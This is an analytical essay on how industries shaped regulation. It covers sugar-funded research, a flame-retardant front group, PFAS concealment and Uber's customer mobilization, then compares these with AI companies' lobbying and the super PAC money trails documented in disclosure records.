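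UCSF's *Sugar papers reveal industry role shifting national heart disease focus* (2016) reports that the review found "no doubt" that the only dietary change needed to prevent heart disease was to eat less cholesterol and replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat. The foundation acted soon after the bad publicity, which fits the idea that industries organize when they feel threatened. Its dental strategy fits less well, because it was in place by 1950, long before the government planned its program.

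In *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?*, published in *Science*, the historians Johns and Oppenheimer (2018) argued that such accounts stretched the comparison with tobacco too far. They pointed out that Hegsted's group had just finished a study in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry, which had paid for the study, disliked the result. The sugar industry paid the same scientists to review the literature only after learning of these findings. According to CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), the historians also stressed that food companies funded researchers on both sides, and that scientists did not yet have to disclose such funding. They found no "smoking gun," but said they were not defending the sugar industry.

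When the study came out, Slate Star Codex's *Some Context For That NYT Sugar Article* (2016) similarly argued that the meat and dairy industries sponsor nutrition research too, so exposing a single payment can make one industry look uniquely guilty.

In *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, a 2018 letter to *Science*, Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and Glantz replied that the Harvard review had applied a double standard to the evidence against sugar, and that Hegsted's willingness to displease the dairy industry had no bearing on this. They also denied having concluded that the review meaningfully shaped dietary policy. Johns and Oppenheimer answered in the same issue by citing remarks that members of the UCSF group had made to journalists, including one that the review helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades."

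Johns and Oppenheimer have the stronger argument about policy. The American Heart Association was already telling Americans to limit saturated fat, while the case against sugar had far less support among experts. One paid review can't have caused a consensus that was largely in place before it appeared. The UCSF group's denial is also not quite right, since the abstract of the 2016 study describes an industry research program that "successfully cast doubt" on the hazards of sugar. That is a claim about the program's effect, and letters between a trade group and its scientists are not enough to support it.

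Their defense of the review is less convincing. If many industries paid for research, that explains why nobody thought to disclose the money, but it doesn't make the money harmless. Although Hegsted had shown independence from the dairy industry, the sugar industry didn't need to change his mind. It could pay respected scientists who already held a convenient view to elaborate on it. Farrell's study of climate texts ran into the same difficulty, because it is hard to tell whether funding changed people's opinions or went to people who already held them. Stare's ties to the industry also lasted. *In defense of sugar* reports that Stare began advising the foundation in 1965 and later became a key member of a nutrition council that Amstar, then the largest sugar manufacturer, had recruited to help answer attacks on sugar.

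The evidence that the industry withheld unfavorable results is stronger. Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017) found in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies* that the foundation paid for animal experiments, then ended the funding and never disclosed early results that strengthened the case against sugar. Customs about naming sponsors don't explain this conduct, although a sponsor may drop an unfinished study for many reasons.

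### Citizens for Fire Safety

Flame retardant makers, unlike the sugar industry, wanted to keep a regulation. Since the 1970s, California had required furniture to pass a test involving a candle-like flame, and manufacturers usually passed it by adding flame retardants to the foam. The state's market was so large that the rule affected furniture sold across the country. When legislators considered changing the rule, they heard from the Citizens for Fire Safety Institute, which described itself as a coalition of ordinary people dedicated to protecting families.

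The institute's star witness was David Heimbach, a burn surgeon, who told California lawmakers that a baby girl had burned to death in her crib for lack of flame retardants. Patricia Callahan of the *Chicago Tribune* found that he had described different babies on other occasions. All of them had supposedly died in his Seattle hospital after candle fires. Her colleague Sam Roe went through 16 years of medical examiner records and found nobody who had died that way. In the investigation that Callahan, Roe and Hawthorne published in May 2012, Heimbach admitted that his California testimony was "an anecdotal story" rather than something he would call absolutely true under oath.

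Callahan traced the group's money through tax records, corporate franchise reports and lobbying disclosure forms, according to the reporters' account for the Association of Health Care Journalists. The three largest manufacturers of flame retardants had founded and funded the group. Hawthorne, in *Chemical firms reviewing flame retardant advocacy efforts*, named them as Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL Industrial Products, and reported that they had appointed top executives to lead it. People who look for front groups today still begin with such records, but the reporters needed internal papers to uncover the tobacco industry's role. In a collection of 13 million tobacco records, they found that cigarette makers had been reluctant to alter the cigarettes that were starting house fires. The companies had instead placed a lobbyist inside the National Association of State Fire Marshals and used the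 association to promote flame-retardant furniture.

Albemarle and Chemtura maintained that their products were safe and effective, and Chemtura strongly disagreed with the paper's main findings. The industry nevertheless closed Citizens for Fire Safety, and California replaced its rule. The new standard, mandatory from January 2015, tests whether furniture materials resist a smoldering cigarette, and manufacturers can meet it without flame retardants. Congress later made it the national standard. The exposure of the front group was only part of the reason the rule changed. The *Tribune* also publicized government and independent research in which flame retardants gave no meaningful protection from furniture fires, which made the old rule hard to defend regardless of who supported it.

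In Yandle's terms, the chemical makers were bootleggers who hired their own Baptists. The chemical industry's main trade association may have done the same in 2009. *The truth will out*, a blog post by the environmental advocacy group EDF, describes a similar coalition that the association set up that year to create the impression of public support for its preferred chemical safety law. Industry sometimes funds support for safety rules, so a group that favors one deserves the same questions about its funding as a group that opposes one.

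### PFAS

PFAS are long-lasting chemicals that manufacturers have used since the 1940s in products such as nonstick pans, fabric treatments and food packaging. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) read 39 documents from 1961 to 2006 that the attorney Robert Bilott had gathered through lawsuits, and compared them with published research on toxicity. Many of the documents concern PFOA, a PFAS also known as C8, which 3M manufactured and DuPont used to make Teflon.

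| Year | What the documents record |
| --- | --- |
| 1961 | DuPont's chief of toxicology finds that Teflon materials enlarge rats' livers at low doses and advises handling them "with extreme care" |
| 1970 | An internal DuPont request notes that the company's laboratory has found C8 highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed |
| 1979 | Two dogs die two days after a single dose of a C8 salt |
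| 1981 | DuPont learns that two of eight babies born to exposed workers had eye or facial defects. It moves women away from C8 but tells employees it knows of no birth defects caused by the chemical |
| 1990 | A DuPont laboratory links C8 to testicular tumors in rats |
| 1991 | A draft DuPont press release denies any known ill effects in humans at the levels detected near a plant |

The 1981 documents are the most damaging. Two cases among eight pregnancies can't prove that C8 caused the defects. But researchers had also seen eye changes in the fetuses of exposed rats, and DuPont took the danger seriously enough to move the women. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* (2026) adds that 3M researchers had found PFAS in fish by the 1970s.

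Gaber and colleagues give two figures, 40 years and at least 21 years, for how long the companies knew about the harm before everyone else. The longer one seems to run from the 1970 finding to about 2011, when a science panel created by a legal settlement began linking C8 to human disease. But journals had been publishing evidence of liver damage in animals since the 1980s, so the shorter figure is safer.

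The main tactic in these papers was leaving unfavorable results unpublished, which Gaber and colleagues call "the production of silence." They found no sign in the archive of a campaign to fund favorable research like the sugar industry's. But thirty-nine documents are very few, and *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* describes other internal papers that set out a strategy to "command the science" on PFAS. The lack of evidence for such a campaign may therefore partly reflect which documents Bilott's cases happened to produce.

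US law already required companies to report substantial risks from their chemicals, but such a duty is much less effective when only the company knows what it has found. The Environmental Protection Agency did not act against DuPont for failing to report until 2004, after a private lawsuit had brought out the evidence. DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties and $6.2 million for environmental projects, when C8 was bringing in about $1 billion a year.

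### What archives can establish

Company papers are good evidence of payment, knowledge and intent, because invoices, laboratory reports and strategy memos record them directly. A company's effect on policy is much harder to prove, since it depends on what officials would have done anyway. Its own account of its influence is weak evidence. In February 1970 the sugar trade group told its scientific advisers how closely it had worked with the government's task force on tooth decay, but trade groups have good reason to exaggerate their achievements to their supporters. A government draft that changed after the industry commented on it would be better evidence.

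It's also hard to tell from an archive how typical a company is. Courts open the files of companies that have been sued, often after people have been hurt. A company that studied a hazard, found little and published the results is unlikely to leave such a collection behind. Gaber and colleagues also took their list of tactics from earlier research on tobacco, drug, lead and plastics companies, which makes similarities easier to notice than differences. To their credit, they reported the tactics they did not find.

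### The comparison with AI companies

Histories of this kind entered AI policy through an official report. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three academics to advise California on how to govern AI. In the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take lessons from tobacco, as a consumer product, and from the energy industry. They conclude that governments should draw on companies' expertise but need independent ways to verify the companies' safety claims. They do not argue for or against any particular bill.

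This use of the history is sensible because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If companies hold safety evidence that nobody else can see, officials need a way to check it even when the executives are honest. The DuPont case also points to a weakness in laws like SB 53, which requires developers to report critical incidents that outsiders may have no other way to learn about. The law's whistleblower protection helps, but only if an employee is willing to come forward.

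Showing that AI companies are deliberately repeating the tobacco strategy would take much more evidence, and no comparable archive exists for them. The collections that Akselrad and Proctor describe cover tobacco, drugs, chemicals, food, firearms and fossil fuels. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made some of the company's emails public, but they mostly concern who would control it. Anyone who claims that an AI company privately believes its products are dangerous while it works against regulation has to rely on public statements, former employees and disclosure records. Some of the companies' funding of AI research is also public, but the payments alone don't show what the companies wanted from them.

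The comparison breaks down in other places as well:

- Several AI developers publicize the risks of their own products. 3M and DuPont compared the toxicity of C8 to that of table salt, whereas Anthropic's leaders warn openly of severe dangers to national security.
- The worst harms from frontier AI are still predictions. DuPont had sick animals and workers' medical records, while a memo about a future AI catastrophe would mostly record somebody's forecast.
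- C8 was the same molecule in 1961 and in 2000, so old results stayed relevant. AI companies replace their models within months, and a finding about one model may not hold for the next.
- Outsiders can test an AI model once a company releases it. Until at least 1990, researchers could not buy the labeled form of PFOA they needed to trace it through the body. This advantage disappears for models that a company uses only internally.
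- DuPont and 3M shared their toxicity studies and coordinated what they told employees. Anthropic and OpenAI's president fund opposing political networks, and the two companies have a commercial reason to expose each other's failures.

AI companies' public warnings are weaker evidence of openness than they seem, because a company can talk freely about the dangers of AI in general and still keep quiet about a particular failure. For example, OpenAI acknowledged its part in the July 2026 intrusion five days after Hugging Face had disclosed it, though an investigation may explain the short delay. If AI companies are hiding anything, it is more likely to be specific test results and incidents than the general idea that AI is dangerous, and public warnings can't show whether they are hiding those.

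## How ride-hailing companies mobilized customers and moved the fight to state capitals

Flame retardant makers invented a coalition of ordinary people because they didn't have a real one, but Uber and Lyft, whose phone apps match passengers with drivers in private cars, had millions of satisfied customers. From about 2014, the two companies asked those customers to lobby city officials and asked state legislators to overrule cities that held firm. AI companies also have very large numbers of users, so it matters how well this worked and why.

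Cities had regulated taxis for decades when ride-hailing companies such as Uber set out to change the rules. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) coined its title phrase for businesses that make changing the law a significant part of their plan. It contrasts them with carmakers, which lobby against emissions standards but were not founded on a plan to repeal them. Frontier AI developers are closer to the carmakers, since they mostly try to prevent or soften new rules.

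### New York, 2015

By July 2015 Uber was dispatching about 25,000 cars in New York City, up from fewer than 100 four years earlier, according to WNYC's *Uber and City Broker an 11th Hour Deal*. The city had 13,000 yellow taxis. Mayor Bill de Blasio, who blamed the new cars for congestion, supported a bill that would have limited Uber's growth to 1% during a yearlong traffic study.

On 16 July Uber added an option to its app called "De Blasio's Uber." Users who tapped it saw a 25-minute wait and a request to email the mayor and the City Council. An earlier draft of Barry and Pollman's article (2016) says City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. Uber had already offered free rides to people willing to protest at City Hall, and free T-shirts and sandwiches to passersby who joined in. It also ran television advertisements arguing that the cap would hurt New Yorkers who weren't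 white. WNYC's *To Fight City Hall, Uber Plays to Race* (2015) reported that some of the campaign's consultants had worked on a similar campaign for charter schools that made de Blasio back down the year before.

The 25-minute figure was misleading because riders saw Uber's own forecast where they normally saw the actual wait for a car. The cap would have left every existing car on the road. Uber's spokesman told Quartz that the number was a "rough estimate" of waits after a year of the cap, given that 25,000 New Yorkers were trying the app for the first time each week.

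On 22 July, the day before the council was due to vote, the city dropped the cap and Uber agreed to a four-month study (Los Angeles Times, *New York City strikes Uber deal*, 2015). Council staff told WNYC that the bill would have passed, which suggests that the campaign had more effect on the mayor than on the council. But the emails and advertisements arrived at the same time, so nobody can say how much the customers contributed. Three years later, in August 2018, the council voted for a cap.

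### Austin and the Texas legislature

In Austin, the dispute was over background checks. In December 2015, the City Council passed an ordinance requiring ride-hailing drivers to be fingerprinted, as taxi drivers already were. Uber had spent the autumn attacking Ann Kitchen, who led the council's work on the issue, and had added a "Kitchen" option to its app that offered riders a horse and buggy.

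After the vote, supporters of the companies collected more than 25,000 certified signatures for a replacement ordinance without fingerprinting (The Texas Tribune, 2016). This forced a referendum, the first on such rules in a major US city (Fortune, 2016). The companies paid for television advertisements, mailers and free rides to the polls, and promised to leave if they lost. They lost by 56% to 44% on 7 May 2016, when about 17% of eligible voters took part (Austin Monitor, *Prop 1 ride-hailing measure is soundly defeated*, 2016). *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery et al., 2018), a study for two labor advocacy groups, estimates that the companies spent $8.6 million, or about $200 for each vote they received. Both companies stopped service two days after the referendum. Smaller services that accepted fingerprinting, including a new nonprofit called RideAustin, took over much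 of the business.

The companies got what they wanted from the state instead. Uber had 26 lobbyists in Texas for the 2017 legislative session and spent between $820,000 and $1.6 million, far less than the referendum had cost. Austin's mayor testified against the state bill, as did officials or representatives from Dallas, El Paso, Houston and San Antonio. The legislature passed it in May 2017 and Governor Greg Abbott signed it. The law ended Austin's fingerprint checks, city driver permits, limits on surge pricing and 12-hour limit on a driver's day, and Uber and Lyft returned at once.

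By Borkholder and colleagues' count, Texas was one of 41 states that had by then taken away some or all of their cities' power to regulate ride-hailing. In *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates* (2017), the Texas A&M Transportation Institute, which has no stake in the labor dispute, counted 39 states with detailed ride-hailing laws and found that these often overrode local ones.

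Borkholder and colleagues give two reasons why the companies preferred state capitals. States, unlike cities, can largely decide whether a driver is an employee, and by 2017 half the states had passed laws presuming or declaring that ride-hailing drivers were not employees. State legislators also knew less about taxis than city officials did, and heard less often from taxi companies, drivers and disability groups. In Florida, a senator's staff emailed Uber a first version of the bill and called it "our Uber language."

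The companies publicly complained about a "patchwork" of local rules, a word that opponents of state AI laws now use. Borkholder and colleagues reply that a company able to change its fares every few minutes can cope with rules that differ between cities. Their argument is only partly convincing, because a fingerprint check takes staff and paperwork as well as software. But the patchwork complaint doesn't explain why the single statewide standard had to be weaker than Austin's.

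*Uber Über Regulation?* examined the 40 largest US cities and found that 77.5% approved ride-hailing, even though taxi interests had some success in limiting it. Most officials seem to have preferred the ride-hailing companies, as many of their constituents did.

### California's Proposition 22

California, by contrast, passed a law in 2019, Assembly Bill 5, that made it much harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors. In August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to reclassify their drivers. Both threatened to suspend service in the state, but an appeals court put the order on hold. By then they were backing Proposition 22 with the delivery companies DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates. The ballot measure would keep app-based drivers as contractors while giving them minimum earnings and some help with health insurance.

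The companies spent about $200 million on the measure, then a record for California. Opponents, mainly labor unions, spent about $20 million. In November 2020 the measure passed with nearly 59% of the vote. A trial judge struck it down in August 2021, an appeals court restored most of it in March 2023, and the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in July 2024. The legislature can't easily undo the result, because the measure requires a seven-eighths majority for most amendments.

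The vote on Proposition 22 is poor evidence of what customers thought, because the companies' side had ten times as much money as its opponents. But the companies had also heavily outspent their opponents in Austin, and lost. One likely reason for the different results is that passengers in Austin were voting on whether to give up a safety check on their drivers, while those in California were voting on whether to keep their fares down at some cost to drivers. Turnout was also far higher in 2020, when the presidential election brought out many people who would not vote in a city referendum in May.

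### What Uber executives said in private

The Uber Files are more than 124,000 internal documents from 2013 to 2017, including over 83,000 emails and text messages. The *Guardian* and its partners began publishing stories from them in July 2022. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Mark MacGann, Uber's former chief lobbyist for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, leaked them.

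In the most quoted exchange, during taxi protests in Paris in January 2016, Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, wanted a counterprotest. MacGann warned that far-right thugs had infiltrated some of the taxi drivers' demonstrations, and proposed looking at civil disobedience that would keep people safe. Kalanick replied, "If we have 50,000 riders they won't and can't do anything," and added that "violence guarantee[s] success," according to Fortune (2022). He also agreed that they had to think about the right place and setup. His spokesperson later denied that he had ever suggested exploiting violence at the expense of drivers' safety. Whatever he meant by his remark about violence, Kalanick was treating customers as a crowd he could deploy for political effect.

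Other documents describe ordinary lobbying on a large scale. Uber planned to spend as much as $90 million on lobbying in 2016, according to Computing's *Uber used tech 'kill switch' to stymie investigators*. Emmanuel Macron, then a minister, argued for the company inside the French cabinet, while Olaf Scholz, later the German chancellor, opposed it. According to notes of a 2016 meeting, which ICIJ published, Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte advised Kalanick to stress the positives because "this will make you seem cuddly."

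These papers have an advantage over the sugar and PFAS archives because they include casual messages that executives sent each other as events unfolded. Like those archives, they are weak evidence of whether the lobbying worked. MacGann ran much of the lobbying himself, and the leak covers only the files he had.

### How customers gave the companies power

Political scientists usually explain business influence by lobbying and donations, or by politicians' fear that companies will take investment and jobs elsewhere. Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, add a third source, which they call platform power. When people rely on a service every day, politicians have a reason to leave it alone, often before the company asks for anything. Companies with this advantage should be unusually willing to fight in public, while most businesses would rather meet quietly with a regulator.

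They expect the alliance with customers to fail when a dispute sets customers' own interests against the company's, as fingerprinting arguably did in Austin, or when it leads people to think as citizens instead of consumers. In Denmark, where Uber lost the argument, opponents concentrated on tax evasion by drivers. The country's largest union paid for comic videos about a character named "Poul Uberman," who praised the new service until his colleagues or his mother-in-law pointed out how it was undermining the welfare state. The videos drew over 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people.

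Customers also need to be voters in the places that regulate the company. Uber's riders mostly live in the cities they ride in, whereas Airbnb's guests live elsewhere, which helps explain why many mayors were stricter with Airbnb. In New York, hotel unions, hotel companies, tenants and housing advocates formed a coalition against Airbnb. Culpepper and Thelen call this coalition a countermovement, which treats Airbnb as the original challenger and the supporters of regulation as reacting to it.

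*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) puts less weight on customers' own power. It describes how a new company first ignores the existing rules, and how the fight over regulation then produces a second set of rules alongside those for taxis. Customers and drivers take part, but mainly through organizations that speak for them when it suits those organizations. Uber was willing to mobilize drivers against a cap on cars. But *Labor Platforms and Gig Work* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2017) reports that when Uber cut fares, drivers who protested in several cities had to organize themselves and mostly failed.

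Texas supports the second account. The companies' customers could not win them a referendum, but traditional lobbying then won them a state law. Customers seem to have been most useful against individual officials who had never faced public anger. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its users the contact details of the official responsible. Hundreds wrote to him within days, and the state's transportation secretary soon told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. But Barry and Pollman note that Uber had also hired a team of lobbyists there.

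### Whether this was astroturfing

Most of Uber's campaigning through its app was not astroturfing, because Uber openly asked customers to email the mayor and real customers chose to do it. They also had good reasons. Collier and her coauthors, who are critical of how Uber treats drivers, write that people widely regarded the company as a significant improvement on taxis, with more cars, faster pickups and lower prices. Pollman and Barry think such campaigns might improve policymaking by making it easier for ordinary people to take part, though they worry about cases where a company's interests diverge from the public's.

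The free sandwiches come closer to astroturfing, since a reporter at City Hall could easily mistake a hungry passerby for a committed supporter. The better objection to the rest of the campaign is that Uber chose the question and supplied the facts. It gave riders a button to oppose the cap but none to support it, and they wrote to the mayor after seeing a wait time that Uber had made up from its own forecast. In 2016, after Facebook urged its users to support a free but limited internet service, India's telecommunications regulator similarly accused the company of turning a consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll" and ruled against it.

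### Whether AI companies could do the same

Most of the AI rules now under discussion would take less from users than Austin's ordinance took from ride-hailing customers, who lost their usual app within two days of the vote. Chatbot users would notice nothing if a developer had to publish a safety framework, and a licensing rule would mostly delay models that nobody has used yet. Users would notice a rule that withdrew an existing model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, enough users complained that it restored the model for paying customers within days. A company can also create a loss by withholding a product, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept a new model out of the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation.

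The AI industry also starts with less goodwill than Uber did. In a 2018 survey that Culpepper and Thelen cite, 74% of respondents around the world trusted technology companies to do what is right, whereas surveys now generally find Americans more worried than excited about AI. People also tend to think about jobs and catastrophic risk as citizens rather than as consumers. Uber could present its opponents as a taxi cartel protecting its profits. The movement for AI regulation has no equally unpopular industry behind it, although its opponents try to cast Anthropic in that role.

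Preemption is harder to get for opponents of state AI laws than it was for Uber and Lyft. The ride-hailing companies could lobby fifty state legislatures one at a time, and losing in one did not hurt them in the others. Opponents of state AI laws need Congress, which has already refused them once.

Uber and Lyft were fierce competitors, but they jointly funded the Austin campaign and left the city together. AI developers are not united in this way while Anthropic and OpenAI's president fund opposing networks. If one developer left a state over a safety law, its rivals would take its customers, much as RideAustin took Uber's and Lyft's.

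Uber and Lyft lost a public vote but had the result overturned within thirteen months, so AI companies that lose in one venue could still win in the next. The lobbying that overturned the vote needed no popular support and cost a small fraction of what the referendum campaign did, so AI companies and their investors could easily afford similar lobbying. A mass campaign by AI users is much less likely until lawmakers propose to take away something people already depend on.

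## What lobbying and campaign finance records show

Most of what the public knows about the AI industry's political spending comes from legally required reports, because no AI company has had a leak comparable to the Uber Files. These reports are good evidence of who paid whom, but they are easy to misread. Published totals for Leading the Future, for example, range from about $75 million to more than $140 million, and the difference doesn't mean that anyone lied.

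### What each register requires

| Register | Who files, and when | What it shows | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal lobbying reports | Companies with their own lobbyists, and lobbying firms, within 20 days of the end of each quarter | Total spending, broad issues, specific bills, lobbyists' names, and which chambers and agencies they contacted | The position taken, spending per issue, and the officials they met |
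| Federal Election Commission (FEC) reports | Super PACs and other political committees, quarterly or monthly, with extra reports around elections | Donors of more than $200, transfers, payees and the purpose of each payment | Who funded a nonprofit donor, and whom a contractor paid |
| Nonprofit tax returns (Form 990) | Most tax-exempt groups, once a year, up to ten and a half months after the financial year ends | Income, spending, grants to other groups, top salaries and largest contractors | Donors' names |
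| State registers | Lobbyists and committees active in that state, on its own schedule | State lobbying and spending on state elections | Varies by state, and often the position taken |
| EU Transparency Register | Organizations that want to meet senior EU officials, once a year | Lobbying costs (in broad bands for companies), staff numbers and the EU laws they follow | Exact costs, and lobbying of national governments |

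FEC reports of election spending appear fastest. A group that spends $10,000 or more for or against a federal candidate must report it within 48 hours, and in the last 20 days before an election it must report $1,000 or more within 24 hours (PaidForPolitics, *Late money*). For example, the conservative group Americans for Prosperity Action disclosed on 7 October that it had paid a firm $262,500 two days earlier for canvassing in Alaska's Senate race (*24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures*, 2026). Its treasurer certified, under penalty of perjury, that it had not coordinated with any candidate.

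Super PACs disclose their donors' names more slowly. MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2026), a typical post-election report, was filed on 3 December and covers 15 October to 23 November. Someone who gave to a super PAC in the last three weeks of the campaign could therefore stay anonymous until a month after the vote.

Tax returns become available even later, and a nonprofit's return for 2026 may not appear until November 2027. Since 2020, even the IRS has not collected the names of donors to 501(c)(4) groups. These groups can also run advertisements that name a candidate. If the advertisements avoid phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat," the group generally has to file only its annual return, according to NOTUS (2026). The main exception is broadcast advertisements that name a federal candidate shortly before an election, which the group must report to the FEC.

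Federal totals miss spending in the states. A Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on Texas state primaries, according to the Texas Tribune, and Leading the Future sent $3 million to a Florida committee in early 2026. State lobbying registers can also be more informative than the federal one. Colorado and Massachusetts require lobbyists to disclose their client's position on a bill, which shows that such a requirement is practical.

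Unlike the US registers, the EU register is mainly a condition of access, and companies that don't sign up can't meet commissioners or senior staff. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies the entries, put the digital industry's declared lobbying costs at €151 million a year in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta alone declared €10 million. These figures cover all of the companies' EU lobbying, not only their lobbying on AI.

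### Lobbying totals since 2023

The companies' US filings show the same upward trend.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | about $3.1 million |
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | about $26.3 million |

OpenAI spent $1.02 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, nearly four times what it spent in all of 2023. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles lobbying filings, counted 458 organizations lobbying on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024. By early 2026, one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI, according to a Public Citizen analysis described in Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026).

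On the federal disclosure form, lobbyists must list the issue and usually the bill number, but they don't have to state the client's position. Companies for and against the ten-year ban on state AI laws proposed in 2025 could therefore have filed identical descriptions.

Lobbying filings also don't break down spending by issue. Meta lobbies on child safety, privacy, competition and taxes as well as AI, and it reports one total for all of them. That $26 million total far overstates its AI lobbying, but the filings don't show by how much. OpenAI's total is easier to interpret because nearly everything it wants from the government has to do with AI, although that includes energy, chips and government contracts as well as safety rules.

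Counts of lobbyists have errors in both directions. A lobbyist who raised AI once, in a meeting about something else, counts as much as one who works only on AI. But many filers probably described AI work with a phrase such as "energy infrastructure," as Sludge notes, and a search for "AI" misses them. The growth is probably real, but the exact share deserves little weight.

Adding companies' lobbying reports to those of outside lobbying firms also counts some money twice, because a company's total includes what it pays those firms, and they report the same money as income. The double-counting error is much larger in the election accounts.

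### Leading the Future's accounts

Lobbying is a smaller part of the spending than campaign contributions. In 2025, Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $25 million, about eight times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying that year.

| Group | Money in | Money out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future (super PAC) | About $75 million: $50 million from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, and $25 million from the Brockmans | About $52 million by early November 2026, including $40 million to Think Big and American Mission |
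| Think Big (super PAC) | $20 million from Leading the Future, and at least $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway | $21.3 million through one Delaware company |
| American Mission (super PAC) | $20 million from Leading the Future, and at least $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises | $17.4 million through another Delaware company |
| Building the Future (super PAC for data centers) | No donations reported by 30 September 2026 | About $400,000 on a South Carolina Senate race |
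| Build American AI (nonprofit) | $5 million from Leading the Future, and other donors it need not name | Largely undisclosed |

The $75 million combines the $50.3 million the super PAC reported receiving in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS, and the $25 million it reported for the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The super PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin's (2026) *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

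The super PAC's bank balances make it unlikely that this total omits a large donation. The group ended 2025 with $39.3 million. Adding the $25 million and subtracting the $13 million it sent to affiliates in the first quarter gives $51.3 million, close to the roughly $51 million it reported. It then transferred $20 million in the second quarter and ended June with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

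Adding up the receipts of Leading the Future and its two affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, counts some donations twice. In the second quarter, Leading the Future sent each affiliate $10 million that it had already reported as receipts from donors, and the affiliates reported the transfers as receipts too. That $20 million in donations therefore appears as $40 million in the combined receipts. Over the whole period, Leading the Future sent the affiliates $40 million. The three committees' known receipts total about $116 million, or about $76 million after subtracting the transfers.

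The same error affects spending figures. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, reports that Leading the Future had disbursed about $52 million, while Hashim and Irwin put the network's spending at $28.4 million by mid-October. Most of the $52 million was transfers to affiliates, which spent the money later, if at all.

The network's own totals are higher still, and double counting doesn't explain them. In January 2026 it announced that its super PACs and nonprofits had together raised $125 million and had $70 million in cash. Its three super PACs reported just under $50 million in cash, so the other $20 million or so was most likely in the nonprofit. The remaining $55 million of the $125 million had either been spent or never arrived. The super PACs had spent very little by then, so unless the nonprofit had spent tens of millions in a few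 months, the total probably included pledges.

The next announcement supports this. In April the network claimed "more than $140 million," perhaps $15 million more than in January, although Leading the Future alone had taken in $25 million since then. Some of that $25 million had probably been counted in January as a pledge. Pledges can also fall through. Brockman told OpenAI staff in the autumn that he had no plans to give a second $25 million (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). If the announced totals included that gift, they were $25 million too high.

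Koltai cites FEC filings for $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, but the filings show only about $75 million from them. The $125 million figure matches the network's own announcement. For money that has reached the election committees, $76 million is the better figure. The larger totals are useful mainly as a rough guide to what the network hoped to have.

Estimates of the remaining cash differ as well. Hashim and Irwin found more than $20 million across the network in October. Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), gives $34 million. The main super PAC would have about $23 million left ($75 million minus $52 million), so the affiliates would need to hold about $11 million to reach the higher figure.

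### From donor to advertisement

If Marc Andreessen gives Leading the Future a dollar, its next FEC report lists his name, the date and the amount. If it passes the dollar to American Mission, both committees report the transfer. If American Mission then spends it on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress in Texas, it must report that too. The Texas Tribune used such filings to find that American Mission spent about $747,000 supporting Gober through late February. The advertisement is in Google's public archive of political advertising. It calls Gober a "MAGA warrior" and doesn't mention AI, so a viewer would have to look up American Mission to learn where the money came from.

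The super PAC American Mission pays nearly all its bills through a company called Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big, another super PAC, does the same with Lantern Production Consultants. As a result, outsiders can't tell who filmed an advertisement, who placed it, or how much anyone kept as a fee. An influencer hired by a subcontractor would not appear in the filings.

Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* sets out the evidence for its May 2026 complaint about these payments. By then, Think Big had paid Lantern more than $6.4 million, or 96.8% of its disbursements, and American Mission had paid Summit Ridge more than $4.1 million, or 94.4%. Both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on advertising. Their official addresses are mail centers, according to Bloomberg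 Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). By late October, the payments had grown to $21.3 million through Lantern and $17.4 million through Summit Ridge, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Intercept's figures. The Intercept conservatively put the total at more than $30 million.

It is less clear whether this pattern is legal. A campaign that hires an advertising agency normally reports its payment to the agency and does not have to list the agency's suppliers. Campaign Legal Center argues that this allowance covers only real businesses that deal with the super PAC at arm's length, and that neither company appears to be one. Leading the Future has defended its methods as legal. The FEC deadlocked over a similar complaint about Donald Trump's 2020 campaign in 2022, and it currently has too few members to act on any complaint.

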